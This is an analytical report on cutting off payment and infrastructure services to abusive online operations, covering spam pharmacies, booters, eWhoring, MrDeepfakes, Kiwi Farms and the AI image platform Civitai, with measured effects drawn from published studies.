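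McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, were already placing orders with 40 affiliate programmes. Over two years they attempted 676 orders, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints from brand owners. In all but a handful of cases, the account targeted by the complaint disappeared within 30 days.

The researchers then checked what happened when they next ordered from the same programme. The table compares 48 accounts that disappeared after a complaint with 185 that disappeared without one, perhaps because they had too many refunds or worried the bank.

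| Next order from the same programme | Pharmacy, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly made it harder for sellers to stay with the same bank, but they did not make pharmacies more likely to stop taking cards. After a complaint, 13% of pharmacy accounts stopped, compared with 18% without one. The difference could easily be chance, since the 13% represents only four accounts. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, though this is also based on small numbers (6 of 16 accounts).

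One mid-sized pharmacy programme kept going by replacing the bank accounts it lost. When complaints arrived in November 2011, it had one account at each of two banks. It lost both within two months and opened a new account at each bank. After another round of complaints, it lost those too and moved to two banks in China.

The complaints against software sellers were more thorough. In late November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every programme that sold its products, and pursued each new account they opened. Four banks had handled almost all the payments until then. The programmes now tried eleven others, and many of the researchers' orders failed. One of the original four banks collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons, so the complaints were not the only cause of the disruption. One programme told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for another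 bank, and someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade. A week later, people on the forum were reporting that every programme had closed.

That was a slight exaggeration, because two programmes kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products while still selling pirated copies of other companies' products. Only a brand's owner could complain about its goods, and the other owners had not organised to do so.

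The action against pharmacies was less complete, partly because the trade was larger and more profitable, but it still hurt them. One person paid to bring in customers wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

### What a lost account cost

A seller that lost its account was likely to forfeit the revenue the bank had held back, which could in many cases exceed $1 million, according to McCoy and colleagues. A bank that holds 10% of revenue for 180 days eventually has 18 days' worth of sales. Nearly all of that is a loss to the programme, which has already shipped the goods and owes commission on them. The seller also has to find a new bank. In 2010 Levchenko and colleagues could not find even an intermediary that would provide a working high-risk account in less than five days.

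A pharmacy lost less money when a newer account closed. If the account closed after 30 days, the bank would be holding three days' worth of sales, or 10% of the account's total. In Savage's example, a pharmacy had a profit margin of 16.3%, which would leave about 6% of sales to pay for the new account and the idle days. A pharmacy with those margins might just survive losing an account every month. If it lost one every two weeks, the cost of finding each replacement would have to come out of half the sales.

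A test purchase cost the brand owner a few tens of dollars, and following it up took some work. Few defences against spam do as much damage to the spammer for the money and work they take. Some sellers limited the damage by using several banks at once, and one pharmacy programme sent the researchers' payments through four banks in six months. This meant higher fees and more work, but a single complaint could no longer stop all the programme's sales.

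### How the sellers responded

A complaint depends on a purchase that reaches the bank, so sellers began to screen their customers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned buyers to check their orders, and some asked for identity documents. Real customers also disliked these checks. After one programme demanded photo identification from new customers, a person who sent it buyers reported that only about 10% of the orders were completed. Other programmes stopped accepting new customers. This probably meant giving up most of their business, since an earlier study of pharmacies found that repeat orders could make up 30% of sales.

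Screening also makes test purchases harder to interpret. A failed order may mean that the seller has no bank, or that the seller has recognised the researcher. The researchers had to vary their names, addresses and card issuers, but 247 of the attempted orders in the later study still never reached the stage of a request to a bank. Kanich, Chachra and colleagues, in *No Plan Survives Contact*, describe the practical difficulties of such work as significant and rarely documented. The orders in both spam studies were also limited to Visa.

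Many pharmacies disguised what they were selling. In 2010, close to 90% of their payments carried the correct business code. By 2012 almost half carried a false one, and in the last two months of the study the share was closer to 70%. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. The disguise kept payments coming in, but it made the account easier to close once somebody noticed, because a false description breaks the card networks' rules whatever the product is. A bank could act without a complaint from a brand owner.

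Sellers who lost card payments entirely tried money transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal and bitcoin. According to McCoy and colleagues, none of these kept the programmes that sold software in business. The researchers did not measure total sales, so they could not tell how many customers gave up and how many bought from a competitor or found a free copy.

### Booters and PayPal

A booter is a website that charges a fee to knock other people's computers offline by flooding them with traffic, known as a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Most targets are home internet connections and gaming servers. In 2014 a subscription normally cost between $10 and $300 a month and allowed any number of attacks, each lasting up to a few hours. Operators claimed their customers were testing their own networks.

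Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, describe an attempt to cut off payments to booters, or attack-for-hire sites. For about six weeks between April and June 2014, their software recorded which PayPal account each of 60 booters was using. They then reported the accounts to PayPal, which froze those that had broken its terms of service, along with any money in them. PayPal also looked for other booters on its own.

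The researchers followed 23 booters that had been able to take PayPal at least half the time before the campaign. The average life of a PayPal account fell from 7.84 days to 3.07. The share of booters that could take PayPal on a given day dropped from 70–80% to about half within two days, and later varied between 10% and 30%. Seven of the 23 closed, and most of the others switched to alternatives such as bitcoin. The sample included only booters that used at least one PayPal account after the campaign began, so it may have missed some that gave up immediately.

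These figures also give a rough idea of how long booters took to replace a closed account. PayPal was unavailable 20% of the time before the campaign and 63% during it. If each booter used one account at a time, the average gap between accounts grew from about two days to about five, but that average includes booters that had stopped trying. One that kept trying went through 22 accounts during the campaign, each lasting less than two days on average, and avoided any long outage, so a determined operator could evidently open a new account very quickly. The campaign was expensive for operators because accounts closed so often and each closure could take whatever money they had not yet withdrawn. The owners of one defunct booter posted a notice blaming PayPal for making them pay for servers "out of our own pocket".

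Booters, or attack-for-hire sites, were unusually dependent on PayPal because they were too small to afford a merchant account at a bank. Illegal pharmacies and sellers of fake antivirus software faced about $25,000 to $50,000 in upfront costs, fees and potential fines for each merchant account. Asylum Stresser, a booter whose records had leaked, took in about $35,000 in a year and a half, 99.4% of it through PayPal.

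Many customers of attack-for-hire sites, or booters, would not pay in bitcoin. Lizard Stresser, which accepted only bitcoin, turned fewer than 2% of its registered users into subscribers, compared with 15% and 23% at two booters that took PayPal. Lizard Stresser had been in the news and probably attracted people who were only curious, which may explain some of the gap. Still, 42 of the 225 messages to its support desk mentioned wanting to pay by PayPal.

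Better evidence comes from vDOS, a large booter whose records leaked in 2016. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy) found that vDOS earned over $597,000 in two years and carried out 915,000 attacks. Its income was growing until PayPal intervened. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a cybercrime news site, quotes the researchers' finding that revenue peaked at over $42,000 the month before the intervention, then fell to just over $20,000 a month. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017), a separate analysis of the same records, found that customers who had paid by regulated methods such as PayPal were unlikely to switch to bitcoin.

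Losing PayPal therefore seems to have cost vDOS about half its income, but it stayed in business until police arrested its operators. Attacks may not have halved, because subscribers could launch as many as they liked, and the booter might have lost its occasional users and kept the most active ones. Those who left could also have joined a competitor. Even after police took the much harsher step of seizing 15 of the largest booters in December 2018, the total volume of attacks recovered within weeks.

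Other suppliers could have made it harder for booters to operate. Karami and colleagues subscribed to 15 booters and attacked their own server to see how the services worked. All 15 relied on Cloudflare for protection against attacks by rival booters. The researchers complained to Cloudflare in June 2014 and had received no reply when they wrote their paper.

### When gift cards replace PayPal

In another online fraud, which offenders call eWhoring, sellers impersonate the women in stolen sexual images and charge strangers for pictures or staged video chats. *Understanding eWhoring* (Hutchings and Pastrana, 2019) analysed 6,519 forum posts explaining how to do this. PayPal had been closing accounts used for the fraud, and many sellers had moved to Amazon gift cards.

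Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues (2019) looked at screenshots that sellers had posted to prove their earnings. Gift cards appeared in 934 of them, PayPal in 795 and bitcoin in 35. Gift cards overtook PayPal in 2016, though PayPal remained common.

The move to gift cards probably reduced what some sellers earned, because gift cards sell for less than their face value. Others were happy to spend the cards at Amazon and lost nothing. Neither study compared earnings before and after the move. Sellers often complained that buyers reversed PayPal payments or that PayPal froze their accounts, but they reported neither problem with gift cards.

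Gift cards worked as a substitute because they were easy for buyers to get. The average payment in the screenshots was about $42, and almost anyone with a bank card can buy a gift card for that amount. Buyers rarely had bitcoin, and experienced sellers advised against asking for it. A payment cutoff is therefore likely to do more damage when the next best way to pay is unfamiliar to customers, even if sellers would happily accept it.

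### Persistence

A booter could be back on PayPal within a day or two, because PayPal opened accounts for the general public. A spam pharmacy lost far more time and money when it lost its bank, but most pharmacies still found another. The PayPal cutoff was therefore easier to get around, even though PayPal was a single company and the spam shops relied on three banks.

The software company got further because it never left a programme alone long enough to recover. McCoy and colleagues think that even banks specialising in risky merchants lost interest once they could expect a complaint about any software seller they took on. Sellers then faced a shortage of willing banks, which is much worse than a wait of a week or two. The researchers think that closing accounts "here and there" only raises sellers' costs.

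Someone has to pay for that persistence. The software company had sales to protect and could treat test purchases as a business expense. The victims of booter attacks had no such organisation behind them, and a few academics did the monitoring. They had to write separate software for each booter's site, and some booters soon began giving their PayPal details only to customers who asked. When Karami and colleagues published their results, they were still looking for a way to make the monitoring sustainable.

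## MrDeepfakes and Kiwi Farms: what happened when service providers withdrew

Losing a payment account does little harm to a website that doesn't charge its visitors. Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members are known for harassing people, lost Visa, Mastercard and PayPal in 2016. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, found no effect on its overall activity. Such a site still needs a server, a domain name and usually protection from cyberattacks. In 2022, several companies stopped providing these services to Kiwi Farms. In 2025, MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a service provider. Researchers have measured what happened next in both cases.

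### The closure of MrDeepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are fabricated images or videos that show real people naked or having sex, made without their consent. MrDeepfakes opened in 2018, a week after the discussion site Reddit banned its deepfake forum. It closed on 5 May 2025, posting a notice that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn service.

One week earlier, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or computer-generated. It also requires platforms to remove such images promptly after a complaint, though it gave them a year to set up a removal process. President Trump had already indicated he would sign the bill, and it became law on 19 May.

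The provider may have left because of the Act, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treat the connection as unconfirmed. The provider's departure does not explain why the site stayed closed, because servers are easy to replace and an operator who had a backup and wanted to continue could probably have moved. The new law was one reason to stop, and the risk of exposure may have been another, since journalists at CBC and Bellingcat linked a Canadian pharmacist to the site that year.

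### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro wanted to know whether people shared fewer sexual deepfakes elsewhere after these events. They collected 48 weeks of data, from November 2024 to September 2025, on three other forums. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board, and they call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

Website A is a large pornography forum with a section for deepfakes. Users of Website B label their posts by genre, and the researchers tracked posts labelled "AI-generated", "Fakes" or "Celebrities". They also tracked a 4chan board for sexual requests, where they read the text of 1,000 opening posts and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as the poster's girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

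The researchers used a method called synthetic control, which predicts activity in the deepfake section from a weighted average of activity in the same forum's sections for other kinds of pornography. Simply comparing the weeks before and after the closure could mislead, because a forum may be growing anyway or may be quieter in summer.

In an invented example, the deepfake section gets 100 posts a week before the closure, and two other sections get 80 and 140. With weights of two-thirds and one-third, the average of those two sections is also 100. After the closure, they rise to 90 and 150, so the weighted average rises to 110, which is the predicted number of posts for the deepfake section. If that section gets 160, it is 50 above the prediction. In a real study, software chooses the weights so that the average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible in all the weeks before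 the closure.

To judge whether a gap was unusually large, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the event had affected that section instead. Each time, they divided the average squared weekly gap after the event by the average before it. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio among 27 sections, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 27, or 0.037.

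The table shows the average weekly difference from the prediction over the 23 weeks after the House vote.

| Forum and measure | Difference per week | Rank among sections compared |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
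| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, requests: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The section on Website A received about 17,000 more posts than predicted, out of about 75,000 over the whole 48 weeks. The excess was about 76,000 out of nearly 500,000 on 4chan, and about 2,400 out of 44,000 for Website B's "AI-generated" label. Only posts labelled "Celebrities" fell below the prediction, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

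### Did the users of MrDeepfakes move?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly displaced activity to other sites, but their figures suggest that displacement can explain only part of the increase. They report that MrDeepfakes received 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors in seven years, or about 130 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times as many posts a week. Its extra contributors over the 23 weeks add up to more than 2,500, more than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes. The comparison is rough, because MrDeepfakes was probably busier in its last year than on average, and people who had only watched videos there may have started to post elsewhere. The researchers did not follow individual users from one site to another.

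The timing on Website A also fits this explanation poorly. Activity there began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, weeks before the House vote and the closure. The researchers repeated the analysis using 16 March, the date of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and found a slightly larger gap of 763 posts a week. They suggest that users may have been keeping track of the new laws and choosing their sites in advance. A simpler possibility is that better AI tools increased posting in the deepfake section but had little effect on sections for other pornography. The whole difference would then appear in the synthetic control analysis as an effect of the event.

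The Act may have affected the comparison sections too. It covers real intimate images as well as fake ones, and some sections of Website A share material from paid sites such as OnlyFans. If the Act discouraged posting there, the prediction for the deepfake section would be too low.

The evidence from the other two forums is weaker. An unrelated incident had taken 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and the event came just as its boards were recovering. Only nine comparison boards were suitable, so even the highest possible rank would occur by chance one time in ten. On Website B, users choose the labels themselves, and some may have replaced "Celebrities" with "AI-generated" to attract less attention.

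None of this supports the claim that the closure reduced the total. If better tools were driving growth, they could have hidden a small reduction, but the three forums show no sign of a large one. The researchers also found no evidence that the sites were removing material under the new law, and the data ended before the platforms' year to prepare was over. The study therefore tests what happens when one site closes and similar sites continue undisturbed.

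### Kiwi Farms loses its suppliers

In August 2022 a member of Kiwi Farms falsely told police in Ontario that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. On 22 August she started a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, Cloudflare seemed the ideal target because without its protection, attacks could make the forum effectively unreachable.

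Cloudflare at first defended its policy of serving any customer that broke no law, whatever its content. It stopped serving Kiwi Farms on 3 September, citing an "immediate threat to human life", and said the police were moving too slowly. Other suppliers soon withdrew too.

| Date in 2022 | Who withdrew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare | Activity fell by about 20%, but the forum was still available at a Russian address |
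| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor of Cloudflare | The Russian address went down and activity fell much further |
| 15 September | DiamWall, a third protection service, and the provider of one domain | By 18 September every address was down, and the forum was silent for about a week |
| 23 October | Zayo, which runs one of the world's main internet networks, and several other network operators | The forum was offline for a second week |

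Vu and colleagues had a nearly complete record of the forum's public posts since 2013, along with estimates of its web traffic. They date the two full outages to 19–26 September and 23–29 October, a total of 15 days out of the 120 between Cloudflare's withdrawal and the end of the year. Users could reach the forum at least some of the time on the other 105. Its longest outage was still the 19 days in 2017 when the owner suspended it himself because people were harassing his family.

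The owner needed new suppliers at several levels. He moved the forum to a hosting company he had founded. He and his staff also built their own protection against attacks and sent traffic through other networks. ADL's *Bad Gateway* suggests that extremist sites may find it worthwhile to run their own servers, partly because the remaining suppliers are more reluctant than social media companies to drop a customer. Vu and colleagues do not estimate what the move cost. It clearly took far more work than renting another server, but it was possible within weeks.

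By the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits on Kiwi Farms were all about half what they had been before service providers withdrew. The forum had been growing steadily, so the withdrawals probably caused most of the fall. About 9% of members had written 80% of the posts, and half of this core group stayed, compared with 13% of everyone else. The remaining core members posted almost as often as before.

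The publicity also attracted new people to the forum. Worldwide searches for it rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's announcement, and nearly 1,500 newcomers posted there by the end of the year. For the first two weeks, their posts scored two to two and a half times higher than usual on an automated measure of toxic language. During the outages, many users moved to the forum's channels on the messaging app Telegram, but most soon returned. Activity on the forum's main rival did not change significantly.

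The forum lost half its activity, but Vu and colleagues report that it later returned to its previous level despite further attacks. From May to July 2023 it operated mainly on the dark web, which visitors need special software to reach, and its attempt to return to the ordinary web that July was unstable. The researchers had no data on harassment outside the forum, so it is unclear whether its targets were any safer while it was less active.

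### The companies behind 88 deepfake sites

Other sexual deepfake sites still depend on well-known suppliers. For *The Backbone of Abuse* (2026), published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Sarah Morgan, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid collected 400 web addresses through keyword searches and Google Alerts in February and March 2026. Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, reports that 88 were sites hosting sexual deepfakes. Many of the rest were unrelated to deepfakes. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) mentions gambling, travel and cooking sites that used the same keywords to attract visitors.

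The researchers then used public tools to identify each site's suppliers, and found that five names dominated: Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) gives figures for the 38 sites that carried little else:

- Google supplied the security certificates for 31 sites, which browsers need for an encrypted connection. It also accounted for 20 of the 40 advertising services that the researchers identified.
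- Cloudflare accounted for 34 of the 39 services that direct visitors from a domain name to a server, and 33 of the 43 hosting services.
- Namecheap had registered 13 of the domain names.
- WordPress accounted for 24 of the 27 programs identified for managing a site's pages.
- Proton accounted for 6 of the 19 email services.

Some sites used several suppliers for the same purpose, so most of these figures are not shares of sites.

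The hosting figure probably overstates Cloudflare's role, because its delivery network can hide the company that stores the files. *Cloudflare hides the hosting company*, an analysis by a firm that sells web data, found that this made all the domains at some hosting companies appear to be hosted by Cloudflare.

Cloudflare is also very common among ordinary sites. *Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (2021) found that Cloudflare and Amazon served a large share of the million most popular websites. The fact that so many deepfake sites use Cloudflare therefore does not show that it is especially welcoming to them, but it does mean that Cloudflare could disrupt many of them at once.

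The sample leaves out sites that are hard to find. The researchers found 34 of the 38 dedicated sites in the first two pages of Google results, though some of their searches included a site's name or full address. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a study of deepfakes of European politicians, Shultz (2026) says that the makers of such images had moved "into the shadows" in the previous year, after MrDeepfakes and other large sites disappeared. A sample collected through Google cannot show how many sites have become hard to find, or which companies supply them.

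Cloudflare, Proton and Namecheap did not answer Cole's requests for comment. Google said its rules forbid making money from such material, but it could not investigate without a list of the domains. Asking for a list is reasonable, although Google's own search engine had led the researchers to most of the dedicated sites. WordPress replied that it publishes free software anyone can install and has no control over the sites that use it. Farid answered that a related business, WordPress.com, does host sites, and that some of its services can deliver images for sites hosted elsewhere. Both can be true, but a site that uses only the free software has no WordPress account to close.

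### Why the suppliers stay

Cloudflare regularly ends service to domains over child sexual abuse material, but in the first half of 2025, according to Novaknown, it recorded no voluntary terminations. The difference is partly because hotlines verify child abuse pages and report them to suppliers. For sexual deepfakes of adults, someone has to establish that an image is fake and that the person shown did not agree to it. Morgan and her co-authors looked mainly at celebrities so that they could judge whether the images were fabricated, which they could not have done for a photograph of somebody's classmate.

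This difficulty is a poor excuse for keeping a site that contains thousands of fake celebrity images and little else. It matters more for the other 50 sites, where a supplier might have to cut off a lot of lawful material to remove the deepfakes. Morgan wants suppliers to work with governments and charities on a shared list of verified addresses. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) similarly argue for coordinated detection and removal across platforms. A shared list would spare each company from investigating every site itself and make it harder for any of them to claim they didn't know.

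Cloudflare also says that complaints about content should go to the host, which ADL calls its "pass-through" defence. During the Kiwi Farms campaign, the company argued that giving in would set a bad precedent and that it would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion. The Take It Down Act does little to settle which supplier should act, because its removal duty targets the platforms where people post. A company that supplies those platforms can still treat the material as its customer's responsibility.

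Some companies also make money from the trade. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found at least 9,156 advertisements on Meta's platforms since 10 September 2025 for "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Traffic to ten of the leading nudify sites rose by 4% in the six months to October, which Indicator attributes partly to mainstream companies continuing to serve them. By contrast, most of the sites Cloudflare protects pay it nothing, so it would lose little revenue by dropping them, but it would have to pay people to review complaints.

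### Wider and longer withdrawals

Kiwi Farms shows that withdrawal by more providers can do more damage, at least for a while. Activity on the forum fell by only a fifth when Cloudflare alone left, but stopped once the replacements left too. Campaigners then lost interest. Their tweets fell from nearly 900 on the busiest day to fewer than 100 a day within a few weeks, and to almost none two weeks after that. When the forum returned, hardly anyone was still putting pressure on its new suppliers. By contrast, the software company that complained about pirated copies had pursued sellers from one bank to the next.

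A longer campaign would have reached suppliers that are much harder to replace. Only about 15 companies run the largest kind of internet network, and several of them blocked Kiwi Farms at times. Another hard-to-replace supplier was Harica, a Greek organisation that issued the security certificates for the forum's dark-web address. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke them because of harassment connected to suicides. It received threats, but also one polite message pointing out that only one other authority issued such certificates. Harica postponed the decision the next day, partly because the forum had so few alternatives, which was also what made Harica a good chokepoint.

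A joint withdrawal by the five dominant suppliers would probably close some deepfake sites, particularly those whose operators lack the skill or commitment of the Kiwi Farms owner. It might have much less effect on Website A. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that this forum had its infrastructure in Belize, used several domain registrars, regularly changed the companies that direct visitors to its servers, and ignored removal requests. Such sites could absorb users from those that closed. This seems to have happened after two large American sex-advertising sites closed in 2018, as advertising and visits increased on sites abroad.

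Driving away casual users could still be worthwhile. A person in a sexual deepfake may suffer most when classmates or colleagues come across it, and they might not look for it on an obscure foreign site. This benefit depends on search engines as well as hosts. More than a month after the authorities seized one large deepfake site, Shultz could still find 47 of its entries through Google. The benefit would be small for people targeted on 4chan, where the person asking for the image often knows the victim.

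Vu and colleagues doubt that even a series of court orders against suppliers would work unless the authorities can also arrest or otherwise stop the people who run a site. American authorities have since become more active against deepfake sites. The Justice Department seized several in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026) reports that prosecutors in New York took over 12 more in September, with fake images of 1,200 people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end a year before the New York seizures, so their results cannot show whether this kind of enforcement works better than the loss of one supplier.

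Seizures and hosting cutoffs target the sites where people share the images. Shultz points out that people often make the images with tools downloaded to their own computers, and that these tools keep working after a site goes offline.

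## Civitai: an AI platform that lost its compute supplier and its card processor

Many people who make sexual deepfakes on their own computers got their tools from Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models. Visitors can download the models or pay to generate images on the site. Civitai has lost both the company that supplied the computing power for those images and the one that processed its card payments, so its case is a fairly direct test of whether cutting off services works against an AI business.

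Civitai's users share complete image models and LoRAs, which are small add-on files that let a model draw a particular person, style or act. The site always banned sexual images of real people made without their consent, but until May 2025 it allowed LoRAs of real people and LoRAs of specific sex acts. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how people downloaded one of each, combined them on their own or rented machines, and posted the results elsewhere. Most of the LoRAs of real people were of film stars and minor internet celebrities, but some were of private individuals.

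In 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, a user guessed that 90% of the site was sexual, while Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, put the figure at less than 20%. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 14 months of "bounties", which are users' offers to pay for custom content, and found that adult requests grew steadily and became the majority.

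### OctoML leaves

In 2023 the cloud company OctoML ran Civitai's image generator. It received users' text prompts and produced the pictures on Amazon's servers, so it could see far more than a company that only rents out machines. On 5 December the technology news site 404 Media reported that OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". The site had obtained leaked internal messages and had also seen users' requests for such images and for sexual images of real people.

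OctoML at first indicated that it would keep Civitai as a customer and add safeguards, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Within days OctoML had installed a filter that blocked all sexual images, and then it ended the relationship. Its statement mentioned a commitment to "safe and responsible use of AI" but did not mention any legal duty.

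Civitai tightened its own controls in the same week. It blocked requests that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual words, though 404 Media could still generate sexual images of other celebrities. It also began adding a component to every request with a mature theme to stop the model from drawing children. By that evening, it had applied the component to more than 1.4 million images, which gives some idea of how many requests OctoML had been handling.

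By the morning of Saturday 9 December, Civitai was telling users that it had found a possible new supplier and that sexual images "could be back as soon as tomorrow". It is unclear when they returned. Some models on the generator had kept working throughout, and anyone who had downloaded a model was unaffected.

### What replaced OctoML

Civitai later moved its image generation to Salad, which pays gamers for the use of their idle graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run image models. Salad may not have been the first replacement. In a testimonial on *The orchestration cloud*, a Salad page for prospective customers, Maier says Civitai generates 10 million images a day on just over 600 consumer GPUs, at the lowest prices in the market. A testimonial is not neutral evidence about prices, but the switch may well have saved Civitai money.

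Salad treats adult content as an ordinary category of work. Gamers who install its software take part in generating it by default and have to change a setting to opt out, according to PC Gamer's *An AI company has been generating porn with gamers' idle GPU time*. Civitai did not run short of compute suppliers the way software pirates ran short of banks, because pornography is mostly legal and some suppliers are willing to generate it. Civitai also banned child abuse images itself, so a new supplier could take it on without appearing to accept them.

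Civitai no longer relies on one compute supplier. RunPod, another compute company, trains more than 800,000 LoRAs a month for Civitai's users. Civitai tells software developers that its system "races multiple providers behind the scenes" for each job. Some spam pharmacies protected themselves similarly by spreading payments over several banks, but they paid higher fees. If one compute supplier left Civitai today, the generator would probably slow down rather than stop.

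### The card processor leaves

Civitai switched payment companies in August 2024, moving to Paddle, which also let users pay by PayPal and Alipay (Civitai's *Paddle*, 2024). It did not name the processor that dropped it in 2025, and what is known about the dispute comes mostly from Civitai.

Civitai (2025) says that payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tried to compromise that spring by banning depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes, guns pointed at people and "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. It also stopped creators from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports.

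The processor was not satisfied, and on 20 May Civitai announced that card payments would end on the 23rd. The processor then withdrew a day early without warning. According to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), the new rules had been necessary just to open talks with processors that specialise in risky merchants, so Civitai could not reverse them. It promised cryptocurrency payments within days, bank transfers a week later and cards again "next month".

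On 23 May Civitai went further and banned all models and images of real people. It cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed four days earlier. It also called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Civitai had kept these models even though 404 Media had been reporting on them since 2023. The new law was signed in the same week that Civitai lost card payments, so it is hard to say which mattered more, but only the payment companies had set a deadline for that week.

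Civitai relied on gift cards and cryptocurrency during the 144 days without card payments. On 13 October it began accepting cards again through Stripe, but only on Civitai Green, a separate version of the site without sexual content.

| What Civitai lost | Replacement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation by OctoML, December 2023 | Other compute suppliers | Probably days for sexual images; some models never stopped working |
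| Card payments for non-sexual content, May 2025 | Stripe | 144 days |
| Card payments for sexual content, May 2025 | Cryptocurrency and gift cards | No return of cards by mid-2026, according to a competitor |

### What the gap cost

The number of people buying Buzz, the credits that users spend on Civitai, fell 53%, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. Income at the attack-for-hire site vDOS fell by a similar percentage after PayPal intervened, but Civitai's figures are for buyers rather than income. Before card payments stopped, Civitai had urged users to buy a year's membership or a large stock of Buzz, so some of those who stopped buying may still have been using what they bought in May. Others may have left because of the new rules.

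The survival test near the start of this report assumed that income stops completely when a supplier leaves. Civitai kept some of its income. Suppose an operator normally earns r a day, keeps a fraction f of that during the gap, and has running costs of k a day. It can carry on indefinitely if

fr > k

With the earlier invented figures of r = $1,000 and k = $300, and with f set to 0.47, the share of buyers that Civitai kept, the operator takes in $470 a day and spends $300. It can stay open however long the gap lasts. If its costs were $600 a day, it would lose $130 a day and would have to find a processor before its savings ran out. Civitai said in May that it had "months of runway", which suggests it expected to lose money for a while. It had investors to fall back on, having raised $5.1 million by 2023 in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

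The people who make models also stood to lose money. Civitai pays some of them from a pool that depends on the previous month's revenue, and it warned them that the pool would probably shrink. A payment cutoff can therefore reduce the reward for making new models even if the site survives. This effect matters less for LoRAs of real people, because Civitai had already stopped paying for those.

### Two sites with different payments

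When Civitai brought back card payments in October 2025, it said that its main site would remain "freedom-first" and that this "won't change". But in April 2026 it moved its sexual content to a separate address that accepts only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*. Sogni competes for Civitai's customers, so its account of the payments calls for some caution. Civitai's own announcements, collected in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), show that the main site now blocks sexual content and that in autumn 2026 the company had both card-paying members and a system for cryptocurrency deposits.

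The two sites still share each model's files, reviews and download counts, though a model can have a different title and cover picture on each. The payment companies have kept card sales away from the sexual content, but that content is still part of a business that earns money through cards.

In September 2026 the adult site dropped its rule against sexual content in a "mind-altered state", but kept its bans on drugs in sexual content and on non-consent. Civitai had first banned such states in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. It gave no reason for the reversal, but a site that takes only cryptocurrency has less need to please them. Pressure from processors doesn't so easily explain most of the other restrictions, since Civitai kept a rule against incest on the adult site and clarified what it covered.

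### Why the banned models survived

An image model contains large tables of numbers, called weights, which determine what it draws. Retraining the whole model means changing all of these numbers. A LoRA leaves each original table W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A, so that the model uses

W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, together they contain 16,000, or 1.6% as many. A LoRA therefore takes little compute to train and is quick to copy.

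A downloaded LoRA, like an open-weight model, keeps working after the site removes it. A home computer can run one. Maier's figures for Salad amount to about one image every five seconds per consumer GPU, or more than 16,000 a day.

Civitai's generator also offers some models through their developers' APIs, and users can lose access to these completely. In October 2026 Civitai removed OpenAI's video model Sora 2 because OpenAI had shut down the API, and users had no copy they could run instead.

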